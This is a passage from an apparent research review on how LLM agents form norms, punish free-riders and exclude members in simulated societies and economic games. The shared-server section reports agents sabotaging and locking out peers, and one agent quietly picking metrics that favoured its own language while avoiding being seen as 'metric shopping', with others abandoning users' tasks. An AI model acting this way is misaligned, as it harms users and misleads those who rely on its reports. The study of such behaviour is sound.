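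These results show that the modules work together, but they are weak evidence that agents would develop norms without the modules. The prompts told agents to look for breaches, extract rules and take those rules into account. The starting conditions also favoured the rules that became norms. Agents were evenly split on tipping, yet tipping became established every time, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the two entrepreneurs who supported it. The models may also have already been biased towards tipping. Running the simulation with two entrepreneurs against tipping and one in favour would help separate these explanations.

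The researchers also recruited 30 people to judge agents from three of the runs, one agent per person. Each person read the agent's description, watched a replay of its two days, and rated how well the model's outputs followed from its inputs. The scale ran from 1 to 7, with 6 meaning "agree".

| What the evaluators rated | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Creating rules | 6.44 |
| Following rules in plans | 6.43 |
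| Following rules in actions | 6.40 |
| Combining rules into general ones | 5.97 |
| Noticing breaches and speaking up | 5.86 |
| Finding rules in conversations | 5.77 |
| Checking new rules | 5.14 |
| Finding rules in observations | 5.13 |

The evaluators complained that agents sometimes repeated a thought when they should have drawn a rule from it. They also noticed that nearly every rule got an importance of 80 to 100, so the importance field does little to distinguish one rule from another. They rated how sensible the individual steps looked, but weren't asked what caused the whole group to stop smoking indoors.

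### Looking for the mechanism

In *Behavior Is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) evaluate apparent norms by the mechanism that produces them. According to Chen's summary, they argue that claims of emergence need mechanism-level ablations, in which researchers remove or change one part of a system and check whether the behaviour survives.

In Smallville, one could delete Carlos's record of the smoking ban overnight. If he still didn't smoke the next day, something other than the stored rule stopped him. One could also replace the ban with a rule the models are unlikely to have seen before, such as leaving the café only through the kitchen. Models know a great deal about smoking bans from human text, but they couldn't rely on that knowledge to follow an unfamiliar rule.

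Chen presents the experiment with scripted histories as an ablation of this kind, since an invented record replaces ten real rounds of sharing points between two arbitrarily named groups. Favouritism is the points an agent gave its own group minus the points it gave the other. It was close to zero after a record of equal sharing, and it became negative when the record showed the agent's group favouring the other group. A model that was only reproducing what it had read about group loyalty would not have produced these results.

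Chen used another control to test why favouritism persisted when the group labels were hidden. Candidates were given new aliases so that agents couldn't recognise them, and favouritism in Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 6.58 points to 0.11. This showed that the agents had been favouring particular individuals they remembered, rather than remaining attached to the group.

I find this much stronger than agreement at the end of a run, because changing the record changed the behaviour in the predicted direction.

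 It concerns copying, though. These tests don't show that Chen's agents thought a member who acted differently had done wrong.

### Who supplies the stakes

Anagnou and Salge object that researchers set the agents' goals. Their objection rests on the idea of a stake, meaning something agents act as if they care about. Reactions from others can keep a pattern going only if agents have a stake that other agents can affect. When the prompt supplies both the stake and the payoffs, existing theory predicts much of the outcome, so the experiment can't show which norms agents would bring to a setting where nobody had written their stakes.

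In a donor game by Vallinder and Hughes, twelve copies of a model decide how much to give each other. The prompt tells them to finish with as many units as possible, and the strategies of the better-scoring half carry over to the next generation. In a public goods game by Piedrahita and colleagues, nobody told the agents to maximise anything, but the prompt named the game and explained the payoffs, so a model could easily infer that it was meant to maximise its payoff.

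On this view, agents outside the laboratory also have stakes, but these come from training. Anagnou and Salge call them emulated stakes, meaning that the model acts as though something matters because people in its training text, or the people who rated its answers, acted that way. In an experiment by Bito and colleagues, models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer. They conformed more when the ballot carried their name, when the vote would count in a performance review, or when they would keep working with the same colleagues. Five of the six models showed this kind of conformity, although nobody had offered them points for conforming.

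The outcome must depend partly on the model, because under the same payoffs in the donor game, cooperation rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o. The claim that theory already predicts much of the outcome is therefore too strong. Ferrara (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found that small changes to the personas and instructions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could shift cooperation by 76 percentage points in one leading model, while the same changes shifted it by one point in another. This also weakens the evidence from the donor game, since a difference between two models may partly reflect how each responds to a particular prompt.

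Payoffs can even help to reveal a model's own tendencies. Chen ran the point-sharing task in two versions. When agents could only divide points between other agents, a bare group label produced a median favouritism of about 6 points out of 10 in the models that responded to labels. When they could also keep points, this fell to about 2. Chen interprets this to mean that a model is prompted to act out group membership when it has nothing to gain or lose by its choice. Removing the payoffs may therefore tell researchers little about what the agent would do when it had something to lose.

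When the cost applied, Claude Opus 5.5 copied a group that was generous to the other side, but showed only 0.83 points of favouritism after watching its group favour itself. It seems to have a built-in reluctance to favour its own side, which appeared in an experiment with loaded stakes.

Experiments without explicit rewards still partly have this problem. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents share a limited resource, punish each other and copy successful peers, with no explicit reward signal. But success still depends on the harvest, and the researchers start each society as altruistic or selfish. The agents' written preferences have a similar effect in Smallville. The research group Bau Lab (2026) reports a cleaner example, in which an agent called Doug noticed a repeated manipulation attempt and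 warned another agent, Mira. The two then negotiated a more cautious safety policy without instructions to do so. This is one case with two agents, so it can't show how common such behaviour is.

Anagnou and Salge are right that a points game with a single model is weak evidence of the norms agents would form at work. They propose comparing matched tasks with and without explicit payoffs, and base models with fine-tuned ones. Chen's two versions of the sharing task come close to the first comparison, and the results suggest that researchers need to run tasks both with and without explicit payoffs.

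### Agents fighting over a shared server

Anthropic's shared-server experiment is closer to ordinary work. Researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. At most one could succeed, and none knew about the others at first. The agents had no score to maximise, but the researchers still gave them part of their stake in the outcome by assigning the task. The researchers let the agents decide how to treat each other.

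Anthropic ran 120 episodes of four hours for each model. All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. The episodes then ended in one of four ways:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution, for example to stand down.
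- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going when time ran out.

Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The instructions were the same, so the difference must come largely from the models. Mythos-class models often managed to lock the others out first and only then reversed the lockout and negotiated, so greater capability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

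To reach a truce, the agents had to recognise that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile, then communicate their goals and agree on what to do. In many of the successful episodes, agents left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote "I behaved badly" and said its peers had acted with integrity.

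In that message, an agent judges its own conduct against a standard, which no agent does in the naming game. The truce was an agreement among three agents about one dispute. Before calling it a norm, we would want to see the agents apply it to a new dispute or object when one of them broke it. Anthropic reports how and when the episodes settled but doesn't report any later test of whether the truces lasted. A useful test would be to have one user return and repeat the original instruction, since that would give an agent a reason to break the agreement.

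The harm to users depended on the kind of truce. When agents stopped and asked for help, the work was delayed, but people could choose the programming language. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In the episode Anthropic describes, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' tasks.

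## How agents punish rule-breakers

A truce like the ones on the shared server can only last if breaking it has consequences. Agents can rebuke an offender or expel it, but most experiments on punishment use fines, which researchers can count. An agent spends some of its own tokens to take tokens away from another. Some models hardly ever punish, while others punish so much that everyone ends up poorer. Punishment has rarely raised cooperation among agents the way it does among people.

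### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use the public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and chooses how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including any that put nothing in. A player's payoff is what it keeps plus its share of the multiplied pot:

π_i = (e − c_i) + α(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N) / N

Here, e is the number of tokens each player starts with, c_i is player i's contribution, N is the number of players, and α is the multiplier, which lies between 1 and N.

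Suppose four players start with 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6. If all of them contribute everything, the pot of 80 becomes 128 and each player gets 32. If one keeps its tokens, the pot of 60 becomes 96 and each player gets 24, so the free-rider ends up with 20 + 24 = 44. Each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the player that contributed it. A player that cares only about its own payoff in that round therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do. If all four do this, each ends up with 20.

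In this version, players can punish each other after they see the contributions. Each token a player spends on punishment removes 3 tokens from the target.

| What happens | Contributors end with | Free-rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 each | – |
| Three contribute, nobody punishes | 24 each | 44 |
| Three contribute, one of them spends 5 tokens on punishment | 19 for the punisher, 24 for the other two | 29 |

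Five punishment tokens leave the free-rider with less than the 32 it would have had by contributing, while four would have left it with exactly 32.

The punisher ends the round with 19 tokens, while the two contributors that did not punish have 24 each. If the free-rider contributes in the next round, all three gain 8 tokens each. The punisher then recovers its cost, but the other two benefit without paying to punish. Economists call this second-order free-riding, and it is why a group of willing contributors may still fail to punish anyone.

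### Agents that reward more than they punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play this game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between two groups, each with its own pot. In the sanctioning group, members could spend up to 20 extra tokens to punish or reward each other after seeing the contributions. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target, and each token spent on reward gave its target 1. The other group had no sanctions. The agents could not talk and got new identifiers every round, so none could build a reputation or take revenge on a particular agent.

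The design follows an experiment with people by Gürerk and colleagues, in which nearly everyone eventually moved to the sanctioning group.

| Player | Mean contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
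| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite. Rewards are a weak incentive in this game. In the four-player example, free-riding earns 12 tokens more than contributing, so a contributor would need to receive 13 reward tokens every round to come out ahead, while five punishment tokens aimed at the free-rider would be enough. A threat of punishment also uses no tokens while everyone contributes.

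Punishment lowers agents' earnings, though. Llama's agents contributed the most, and by the payoff formula they should have earned about 51 tokens a round, including the extra 20. They earned 46.8, less than GPT-4o's agents, which contributed less but almost never punished. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so punishment must account for the shortfall, even though Llama's agents gave about 16 rewards for every punishment.

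The last five rows of the table show reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. All of them contributed less than the four conventional models. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the reasons the agents gave. Appeals to cooperation were 63 percentage points more common in groups whose cooperation grew than in groups whose cooperation collapsed. Agents in the collapsing groups more often cited the game-theoretic equilibrium (by 32 points) or the benefits of free-riding (by 28 points). One o1-mini agent noted that nothing in the sanction-free group enforced cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. That is correct under the payoff formula, but the prompt never told agents to maximise their payoff.

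The free-riding result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The evidence comes mainly from o1-mini, because o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each had only one run. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly stuck to about 10 tokens whatever happened, which is rigid but isn't free-riding. The reasoning models also differ from the conventional ones in ways other than reasoning.

Comparing the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning gives better evidence that reasoning can reduce cooperation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had twelve open-weight models play several games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round by default, but prompting it to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points. However, the only reasoning-trained model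 cooperated in 73% of rounds, more often than two of the conventional models did.

### Punishment without a gain in cooperation

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose whether to join a group with sanctions, so agents inclined to contribute may have preferred that group. Measuring the effect of punishment requires running the same model with and without it. Teo (2026) did this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* with six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four agents played ten rounds with the same payoffs as in the worked example, and could assign each other up to 10 punishment points per round.

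| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. It did not raise the agents' final contributions at any size.

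Teo explains the agents' play with level-k theory, which describes players by how many steps of strategic reasoning they take. A level-0 player has no strategy, a level-1 player responds as well as it can to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that a model learns a fixed level for each type of game in training and keeps to it in every round. When the 32-billion-parameter model was asked a single question about how it would respond to others' contributions, it matched them about as closely as people do. During repeated play, though, the models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose, while people's fell. An agent that doesn't adjust its play between rounds won't learn from a fine either.

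The agents often punished the wrong targets. With the 1.5-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, agents that contributed more received more punishment, while the 32-billion model tended to punish low contributors. Some people also punish generous players, and one explanation is that free-riders are taking revenge for being punished earlier. Teo found almost no sign of revenge among the agents. The correlation between punishment received in one round and punishment given in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Calling the fine a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" made no consistent difference.

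Teo cautions that the pattern of targeting is unstable, since it changes direction with model size and shifts with the wording. Teo also notes that the program that read the agents' answers counted unreadable ones as zero punishment, so the recorded amounts are a minimum. If the game applied those zeros, the agents also received less punishment than their peers meant to give.

The prompts, which Teo prints in full, raise a further problem. The one for punishment lists only the current round's contributions. It doesn't mention any punishment the agent has received, and it says targets will not know who punished them. None of the prompts for choosing a contribution mentions punishment. If the agents saw nothing else, they knew of no punishment to retaliate for and had no clear way to connect a fine with the amount they had contributed. The lack of retaliation would then be little evidence about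 the models.

Bin Tareaf ran a similar test with more varied models and the same payoffs. Of the nine models with usable comparisons, four contributed significantly less in the final round when punishment was available, by as much as 53% of the endowment. The failure is therefore not limited to Qwen 2.5. The models that spent most on punishment also had the largest drops in contributions. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

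Part of the contrast with people comes from the starting point. In the human figures that Bin Tareaf uses, people who cannot punish contribute only about 3 of their 20 tokens by the tenth round, so they have a lot of room to improve. Several models finished near the maximum without punishment, and Teo's 7-billion-parameter model already contributed about as much without punishment as people do with it. These models could not have gained 12 tokens. But the starting point can't explain the result for Teo's 32-billion-parameter model, which finished at 8 tokens without punishment and slightly lower with it.

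The high contributions in *Corrupted by Reasoning* are compatible with these results. Its most cooperative models relied on rewards and punished very little, and the study included no run of the same game without sanctions. Its agents also saw five rounds of everyone's contributions, sanctions and payoffs, so they had a much better chance of working out what sanctions were for. A useful experiment would give Teo's agents that history and change nothing else.

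### Whether agents vote for punishment

The experimenter provided the fines in all these games. Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let agents write their own rules. Six agents running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B played one of three games, including a public goods game in which they could already pay to punish each other. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two rules, and the group adopted those that won a majority. In 30 runs, no agent proposed that members should pay to punish free-riders.

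The researchers compared these rules with ones that a search program had found in advance by testing many rule sets. For the public goods game, the program's rules simply required agents to contribute all 10 tokens each round and spend 1 token punishing anyone who contributed less. Groups that had to follow these rules scored 0.472 on a measure of productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.376 for groups that voted on their own rules. The requirement to contribute everything could have produced much of that gain without any punishment.

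Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to pass sanctions against their own members, which goes further than the evidence. They quote a rule from the voting groups that sets a 5% penalty for contributing too little. This is a sanction, although no member has to pay to impose it. Only ten of the 30 runs used the public goods game. In that game, an overseer removed the poorest player every ten rounds, so any agent that spent tokens on punishment moved closer to elimination. The agents therefore had a good reason to avoid punishment they had to pay for, even if they had no objection to sanctions.

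When the researchers lowered the multiplier to 0.75, every contribution destroyed value. The fixed rules still required agents to contribute and punished those that sensibly refused, so punishment enforced a harmful rule. The groups that voted did best, scoring 0.536, compared with 0.513 for groups with no rules and 0.477 for groups with fixed rules.

### Managers with the power to punish

A group can avoid second-order free-riding by giving one member the job of punishing. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) added a manager with this job to a public goods game with five agents and 20 rounds. Workers saw only the total contribution, but the manager saw what each agent had put in. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishment and 10 on rewards, and each token changed the target's payoff by 3. In the elected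 version, agents voted for a manager every five rounds, after campaign speeches and private messages.

The researchers report that adding a manager raised Grok 3's cooperation from 16% to 100%. But the groups with managers could also talk, and talking without a manager had nearly the same effect.

| Model | No talk, no manager | Talk, no manager | Talk and a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.5% and 16% (two experiments) | 95% | 100% |
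| Qwen Plus | 0% | 62% | 56–76% |

Any contribution above zero, even a single token, counts as cooperation in these percentages. Based on them, the manager's power can explain little of the cooperation in either model.

Groups that mixed different models give a fairer test of managers, because these groups could talk whether or not they had one. With an elected manager, all six mixtures cooperated at 99–100%. Without one, the mixture that excluded Qwen still reached 99.5%, while the five that included it fell to between 80.5% and 90%. So a manager seemed to help when a group had a persistent free-rider, although the groups without a manager had only two runs each. Seyedin and colleagues suggest that peers can contain one free-rider but not two. Four Claude agents did keep one Qwen agent cooperating, but the mixture without Grok reached only 85.5%, even though Qwen was its only free-rider.

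Managers may not have to punish workers to get them to contribute. In another experiment, one model managed four workers of a different model, and the records for all six pairings contain no punishments or rewards. Qwen workers still contributed something in 91% to 95% of rounds. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the workers may have responded to the conversation. A manager could also lower contributions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents contributed 19.9 tokens on average when they could talk and had no manager, but 10.0 under a Qwen manager.

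The researchers also varied who could see a punishment:

- **Transparent:** everyone sees who received the punishment, how large it was and the manager's reason.
- **Hidden:** only the target finds out.
- **Anonymous:** the target sees that it lost tokens, but doesn't learn who took them or why.

The researchers then measured how often agents contributed clearly less or more than they had promised. With transparent punishment, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never did. With anonymous punishment, they did so 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of the time, respectively. Qwen broke about 21% of its promises under both conditions. It is plausible that transparent punishment would reduce broken promises, since bystanders can learn from a sanction they see. But the differences are small, and the researchers report no measure of the variation between runs. Also, only the manager could punish, so the target of an anonymous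 punishment could guess who had imposed it.

Elections rarely removed a manager. Single-model groups kept the same manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Several challengers split the vote, which let the incumbent win with a minority. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok offered private deals for votes only when the job paid 5 tokens per round. An agent with sole power to punish may therefore keep that power for reasons unrelated to how well it uses it.

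### Punishing those who fail to punish

A group without a manager needs bystanders to punish rule-breakers. *Outraged AI (2025)* tested single models as bystanders. Over 60 trials, a model saw how one player had treated another and could pay to punish unfairness that hadn't affected it. The study concludes that the models gave more weight to their self-reported emotions than to the cost of punishing. But the other players were simulated, so the model wasn't part of a community whose members could respond.

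In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that a group can get bystanders to punish rule-breakers through a metanorm, a norm of also punishing those who let an offence pass. In his simulations, an agent's boldness made it more willing to cheat, and its vengefulness made it more willing to punish cheats. Agents with high scores left more offspring, so successful combinations of the two traits spread.

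*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) rebuilt this game for GPT-4. Seven agents took a test worth about 50 points. Cheating added 30 points on average, but everyone saw who had cheated. The agents then took turns speaking, and a speaker could give up 20 points to take 90 from another agent.

If at most one agent punishes a cheat, cheating raises an agent's expected score as long as the chance of punishment is below 30/90, or one in three. The chance may well be that low, because a bystander saves 20 points by doing nothing. A metanorm could change this by making bystanders who do nothing risk losing 90 points. Punishing then loses fewer points on average than doing nothing once the chance of that loss exceeds 20/90, or about 22%.

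The prompts gave each agent scores for boldness and vengefulness on a scale of 1 to 7. Punishment was common only when both scores were high, as one would expect from agents instructed to cheat boldly and take revenge. The ten runs with these settings still differed a great deal. In two runs, the agents kept each other in check and nobody punished anyone. In two others, an honest agent punished a cheat, and another cheat retaliated on the first cheat's behalf.

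In two more runs, nearly every agent cheated, and the others punished the agents that punished cheating. They judged that punishing cheats disrupted order when everyone was cheating. Horiguchi and colleagues call this a type of metanorm, but it is close to the opposite of Axelrod's, under which the group would have punished agents for failing to punish cheats. Punishing the punishers instead protected the cheats. None of the runs that Horiguchi and colleagues describe clearly shows agents punishing another agent for failing to punish.

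Even so, punishment upheld the habit of cheating in the two runs. Anagnou and Salge cite a theoretical result by Boyd and Richerson that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other consequences. Frequent sanctions in a log therefore don't prove that agents are enforcing a rule their operators would want.

Horiguchi and colleagues also let the traits evolve over 40 generations. Punishment rose, then settled, while the group's average boldness and vengefulness circled around moderate values. In another version, the agents had short written personalities instead of scores, and a model reworded these descriptions each generation. Cheating became common in one of the five runs and soon disappeared in two others. The outcome depended partly on the group's starting personalities.

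### How much punishment different models use

Agents can also punish without a special punishment option, by refusing to help. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied this in the donor game. In each round, agents meet in pairs, and one agent in each pair may give some of its resources to the other, which receives twice the amount given. The pairings prevent agents from repaying a partner directly, so an agent gains from giving only if other agents hear of it and give it more in return.

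A donor that punishes a miser by giving it little will look like a miser to its next partner, unless that partner knows whom the donor was refusing. Vallinder and Hughes showed each donor what the recipient had last given, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before, and so on for up to three steps. When they cut this chain to one step, cooperation rose less among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents. The longer record may have helped agents tell a justified refusal from a selfish one, or it may just have given them more information about how generous the group was.

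The researchers then let donors spend x units to remove 2x from the recipient. Both amounts disappear, so each punishment leaves the group 3x poorer. The three models used the option very differently:

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect on the group's final resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Fell substantially |

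Claude punished other agents in only 0.06% of encounters, though Vallinder and Hughes say it made good use of punishment. With 12 agents, five runs of ten generations and two games per generation, there were about 7,200 encounters, so Claude punished roughly four times in total. The prompt warned agents that others might punish them, and that warning alone could have raised donations. Chance could also explain the gain. Without the punishment option, cooperation developed in only three of Claude's five runs, the three that happened to start with the most generous agents.

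Evidence on newer models comes from other games and shows the same wide spread. In Bin Tareaf's study, two Qwen3 models, both more recent than any model in the donor game, never punished anyone, but the median model bought punishment in 97% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, much like its predecessor, spent nothing on punishment when it managed workers that ran on other models, but GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus also spent nothing in that role. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. An operator who wants to let agents fine each other would have to test the particular model first, with fines on and off.

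## How agents exclude members

Refusing to deal with an agent is cheaper than fining it, because an agent that withholds help keeps what it would have given. Agents can shut each other out in four ways:

| Route | What the agents need to know | What the excluded agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring one's own group | Which group each agent belongs to | Part of the help, points and trust it would otherwise get |
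| Refusing agents with a bad reputation | What a particular agent did before, from experience or from reports | Help from everyone who believes the report |
| Ignoring or blocking | Which agent a message comes from | Contact, and with it the chance to explain itself |
| Formal expulsion | The member's name or a rule that picks it out, and the result of a vote | Membership, and in some simulations its existence |

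Agents can exclude another agent because it has the wrong label, or not reply to it, even if it has done nothing. A bad reputation depends on a claim about the agent's conduct, which may be false. Expulsion also requires someone with the power to remove the agent.

### Favouring one's own group

Psychologists study favouritism with minimal groups, whose members share only an arbitrary label. Lee (2026) used this method in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, labelling ten agents Kappa and ten Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent faced a random partner and chose one of six acts, such as a compliment, cooperation, criticism or a neutral act. Each act changed trust by a fixed amount on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agents saw their current trust scores. Lee tested six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each condition 20 times.

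When Lee hid the labels, the agents treated both groups alike. When the labels were visible, all six models favoured their own group. Lee's main measure is

H = E[Δt | same group] − E[Δt | different group],

the average change in trust after an act towards one's own group minus the average change after an act towards the other. It ranged from 0.011 to 0.054, and a compliment adds 0.15. By the end, agents trusted their own group more by 0.014 to 0.100. This gap was still growing at turn 500, when an agent had acted towards each peer only about 1.3 times on average.

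Most models directed more of their friendly acts at their own group and more neutral acts at the other group, but agents did not become more hostile. With Qwen3, neutral acts were 30 percentage points more common towards the other group than towards its own. An auditor who counted compliments and criticisms without recording who received them would miss this bias.

Lee's agents gave up nothing by giving compliments, and Chen's point-sharing experiments from October 2026 suggest that this matters a lot. Chen varied how much an agent gave up by sharing points, the groups' recorded behaviour, and how the two candidates for the points, one from each group, had treated the agent personally.

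| What the agent faced | Points to own group minus points to the other (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| A label only, and giving was free | About 6 (median of the 12 models with a large label effect) |
| A label only, and the agent could keep points | About 2 (the same models) |
| Ten rounds of real history as well, with a cost to giving | 3.5 to 8 more, on 11 of 15 models |
| A script in which each group favoured itself | 1.1 to 9.0 |
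| A script in which everyone shared equally | 0.0 to 1.6 |
| A script in which its own group favoured the other | −0.8 to −9.0 |
| Groups that favoured themselves, but a stingy candidate from its own group and a generous one from the other | −1.3 to −8.9 on the 11 stronger models, 0.6 to 4.3 on the four smallest |

When giving meant keeping less, the observed norm mattered much more than the group label. An individual's good record could outweigh both, but only with models capable enough to keep track of individuals. The smallest models kept favouring members of their own group who had treated them badly.

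Testing a single community can be misleading. GPT-6 Astra agents split points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when they built their own history, but favoured their own group by 5.6 points after a script in which others had favoured theirs. A community of these agents may stay fair if it starts fair, but the same agents would copy the bias of a community they joined.

Newcomers can receive less even if they have no record of bad behavior. With 11 of the 15 models, an established member received about 9 points and an agent that had just joined received about 1.

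The pattern is more certain than the exact effect sizes. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.77 points to about zero, but on the nine stronger models the effect stayed above 2 points under every wording.

A small bias in individual agents could still divide a whole community. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated this with 100 simple learning programs in place of language models. Each program has opinions and a distrust score for every other program. Hearing an opinion it agrees with lowers its distrust of the speaker, and hearing one it disagrees with raises it. A biased listener first adjusts how much agreement it perceives:

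h_b = h + b κ_r κ_e

Here h is the actual agreement, b is the strength of the bias, and κ_r and κ_e are the group labels of the listener and speaker, each +1 or −1. The product of the labels is +1 within a group and −1 across groups. With b = 0.5, a mild disagreement of −0.3 with a fellow member becomes +0.2, so trust rises. A mild agreement of +0.3 with a member of the other group becomes −0.2, so trust falls.

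Without group bias, the population could still split into two camps, but the camps were unrelated to the labels. When enough programs had a strong enough bias, the camps matched the labels. At very high bias, trust followed the labels whatever the members' opinions were. In separate tests of whether language models update trust in this way, a model's trust moved in the predicted direction in 86% of 712 cases.

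### When the other group is human

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would also favour other agents over people. Each of 64 agents divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Column 7 split the points evenly, and lower-numbered columns gave more to the first recipient and less to the second.

When agents in two groups chose between a member of their own group and a member of the other, their average choice was column 4.7, 4.2 or 2.8. When both recipients came from the same group, the averages were between 6.5 and 6.9. The agents' bias toward their own group was largest when a gain for one side took the least from the other. The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans, with averages between 6.7 and 7.0. It returned only after the researchers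 tampered with the agents' stored beliefs about whether the others were human.

The paper's title therefore describes what happened after tampering. By default, these agents treated the supposed humans fairly. However, no people took part, and the agents had no points of their own to gain or lose. Agents on a real network often can't tell whether they are dealing with a person, so they may be less reliably fair there.

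### How gossip shuts an agent out

Indirect reciprocity means helping those who have helped others. It lets a group withhold help from an agent that most members have never met:

1. Agent A refuses to help agent B.
2. B posts a message about the refusal.
3. Agent C, which saw nothing, reads the message.
4. C later has the chance to help A and refuses.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied this in a variant of the donor game. If the donor gives, it loses c and the recipient gains a larger benefit b. The two never meet again, and each switches roles for the next round.

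Suppose all agents help only those that have never refused anyone. A donor that gives loses c now but gains b in the next round, when it is a recipient in good standing. If a payoff in the next round is worth γ times the same payoff now, giving is worthwhile when γ ≥ c/b. For example, if c = 1 and b = 3, γ must be at least 1/3. Without public information, a refusal has no consequences, so self-interested agents never give. But universal refusal remains stable even with gossip, so we can't predict from theory alone what agents will do.

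Zhu and colleagues instructed each agent to maximise its own long-term reward. After each decision, the recipient described the donor's behaviour to everyone in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. The games had no fixed end, and γ was 0.99.

| Model | Donors that gave, without gossip | Donors that gave, with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
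| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip raised cooperation with every model, although the last three figures are uncertain, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points from five runs each. In games with a known last round, where cooperation brings no advantage in theory, reasoning models mostly didn't give even with gossip. This fits the idea that they respond to incentives, and it complicates the earlier finding that reasoning makes agents free-ride.

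The researchers also added an agent that always refused and never posted. The other agents gave it less and less as reports about it accumulated. Chen found a similar effect with scripted misconduct. A member caught cheating received no points on 14 of 15 models, while agents treated the rest of its group much as before.

The effect of false reports is harder to assess. Zhu and colleagues added two colluders that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised honest agents. With most models, honest agents still earned more on average than the colluders, apparently because they compared the reports with their own experience. But the average doesn't show whether any single honest agent lost most of its partners. Measuring wrongful exclusion would require tracking how much help each falsely accused agent received before and after the accusation.

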